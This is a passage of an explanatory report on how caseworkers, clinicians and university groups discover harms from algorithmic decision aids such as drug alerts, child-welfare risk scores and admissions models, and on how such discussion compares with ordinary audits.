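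Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert only to infection-control staff, without interrupting them. The dashboard showed the problem, and people who knew the ward offered an explanation that neither the dashboard nor the software check could provide. The masking policy they pointed to is a plausible cause, but this is untested. The evidence for it is mainly the policy's timing, and the paper doesn't report whether overrides fell after a redesign. The known harm was unnecessary interruption, and nobody established that a patient had suffered.

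### Caseworkers discussing a risk score

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions at 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams at these meetings decided which of 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams access to the Douglas County Decision Aide, which produces the same kind of 1-to-20 risk score as the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial. These teams discussed the family's history and the new report and reached a view before looking at the score.

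When the score agreed with their decision, caseworkers moved on to the next case. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that supported the team's view. Caseworkers also paid little attention to scores in the middle of the range, and one called a score of 12 "a very neutral number". They looked for faults in the tool only when its score surprised them. This is a serious weakness in a method for detecting harm, because it will miss any error that the tool and the team share.

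Some of the caseworkers' criticisms were correct. They pointed out that the score didn't use the current report, so it couldn't reflect a new injury or a recent divorce. They had already learned about this limitation in training. Other criticisms rested on a misunderstanding. Several caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool didn't use those records.

High scores changed two decisions. In one case, a score of 16 led the team to reconsider whether a child's cuts came from scratching or from abuse. In the other, a score of 20 led the team to contact colleagues who were already looking into the family. Across all cases, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. The odds of an investigation could have been anywhere from about 60% lower to 80% higher for a score ten points higher.

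In the discussions, caseworkers also raised an idea that engineers could have tested. They said that a family in which a child had died should always get a high score, and that if one didn't, something was wrong with the tool. The paper doesn't describe anyone testing this or passing it to the developers. The county later updated the tool, but the paper doesn't connect the update to the discussions.

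These teams met to decide about families, and the 207 cases alone took about 42 hours of meetings, so it would be unfair to expect them to fully review the tool too. A separate group could have collected the cases in which caseworkers disagreed with the score, along with a sample in which they agreed, and looked for a pattern.

Researchers have rarely observed such conversations in child welfare. Eiermann and colleagues cite only one earlier study that asked caseworkers how they used the scores, a 2022 interview study by Cheng and colleagues. Interviews give workers more time to explain their reasoning, but they depend on memory, and workers may describe a more careful process than the one they followed.

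### Students and professors examine past admissions

*Deliberating with AI* (Zhang, Walker and colleagues, 2023) gave participants the time and tools to examine a whole decision process. Seven faculty members and nine students at an American university took part in four sessions of up to two and a half hours. They used records of 2,207 applicants to a master's programme to build simple models that predicted whether past committees had admitted each applicant, then compared the predictions with the real decisions. The models didn't advise anyone, because the aim was to improve human decisions.

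Participants saw from the models how much past committees had relied on the GRE, a standardised test. This was useful to discuss, but the harm was hardly hidden, since one professor noted that the programme had already stopped using the test. An analyst working alone could also have found this reliance directly from the numbers on the screen.

The records listed only men and women, and one student asked what a model would do with a non-binary applicant. Nobody could have found this gap from accuracy figures for the existing groups, because the data had no non-binary category. Participants also argued that being the first in a family to attend university was a poor measure of social class.

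Students and professors disagreed about which mistakes did harm. Most students preferred a model that admitted some people whom the committee had rejected, because it gave those applicants a chance. Professors worried more about admitting students who would then fail. A metric can count both kinds of mistake, but people have to decide how much each matters, and their answer may depend on who takes part in the discussion. Zhang and colleagues collected many suggestions, from checking reviewers' biases to recruiting more widely, but don't report that the university adopted any.

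### Pooling reports of harm

A single report, such as the AI Incident Database's entry on BlenderBot 3, can show that something went wrong but not how often. Aaron and colleagues' study worked largely because they grouped thousands of short comments by the rule that prompted each one.

Pooling reports can also show whether a problem mostly affects one group. In the invented example, surgical-ward patients aged 75 and over received 300 of the 1,000 insulin recommendations. Suppose 12 of the 20 problems staff report concern these patients. If problems and reports were equally likely for everyone, we would expect 6, and 12 or more would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

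But groups may differ in how readily people report problems on their behalf. If a group receives a share $s$ of the recommendations, and people are $k$ times as likely to report a problem in that group as in the others, its expected share of reports is

$$\frac{ks}{ks+(1-s)},$$

even if problems are equally common everywhere. With $s=0.3$ and $k=2$, the expected share is 46%, and chance would produce 12 or more reports about 15% of the time. The cluster would still deserve a look, but it would no longer be strong evidence of unequal harm. The opposite error may be worse. If nobody reports problems for patients who can't speak for themselves, pooling the reports will make those patients look safe.

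### Silence and missing voices

Members of a group may keep quiet about a harm they recognise. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a professor felt hurt when a colleague defended the GRE, which she thought disadvantaged Indigenous applicants. She looked away from the screen and told the researchers how she felt only afterwards. She also mentioned differences in power between colleagues, such as who had tenure. The researchers had kept students and professors apart to avoid this problem, but hadn't expected it among the professors. Professors also tended to avoid discussing ethnicity in the group, although some spoke about it in private interviews.

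The rules for reaching agreement can also hide a participant's concern. When time ran short in these sessions, the majority decided which information to include in the group's model, and the facilitator broke ties. Majority rule is reasonable for building a model, but a review of harms should probably also record minority views, because one nurse may be the only person who has seen a particular problem.

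Group discussions can leave out people affected by the decisions. The students in Zhang and colleagues' study had all won places, so nobody spoke as a rejected applicant. The Douglas County teams consisted of caseworkers and did not include the parents or children whose cases they discussed. People who are invited may not take part either. Khan and Schnipper emailed about 444 clinicians and got four positive replies, then found 11 more participants through colleagues' suggestions. Those who do respond may be unusually angry or interested.

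According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), small groups can have well-informed discussions but represent few people, while large consultations reach many people but have less depth. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of work by Delgado and colleagues describes current participation in AI design as largely consultative, with people commenting separately on isolated parts of a system. Someone who comments only on a screen's wording has little chance to question what the system is for.

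### Would an ordinary audit have found the same problems?

Most of the findings had another possible route to discovery, and staff already knew about some of them:

| Finding | Another way to find it | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium alert misreads text as a low result | Test the rule with a text entry | Hospital corrected the rule |
| Beta-blocker alert overlooks carvedilol | Staff had already found it | Staff had already corrected the rule |
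| Isolation alert spikes at Mayo | Dashboard showed the spike, but not its cause | Researchers recommended a redesign |
| Douglas County score ignores the current report | Training had already covered it | None reported |
| Past committees relied on the GRE | Analyse past decisions | Programme had already dropped the test |
| Admissions data has only two genders | Review the categories in the data | None reported |

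An audit can also identify many improvements without group discussion. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* analysed past responses to drug alerts, proposed 14 ways to refine the alerts and advised turning off four alerts. The researchers estimated that these changes would remove 32% of the irrelevant alerts.

An audit at Partners could have found the fault in the potassium rule simply by testing it with a text entry, but the fault lasted until someone read the comments. User feedback can help auditors choose which of many possible tests to run. The Mayo case suggests that discussion can also uncover causes outside the alert's code. The spike there came partly from a hospital policy and partly from how nurses understood their jobs.

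None of these studies compared the harms found by a group discussing feedback with those found by an ordinary audit of the same system. There appears to be no controlled comparison showing that discussion finds more. *Cranky comments* compared ways of ranking rules, and the Douglas County trial randomised access to a score, with discussion in both groups. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) examines how discussing a disagreement with an AI affects a person's decision. Researchers could compare discussion with auditing by planting known faults in a set of records, giving those records to a discussion group and an audit team, and counting the real faults and false alarms each reports per hour of work.
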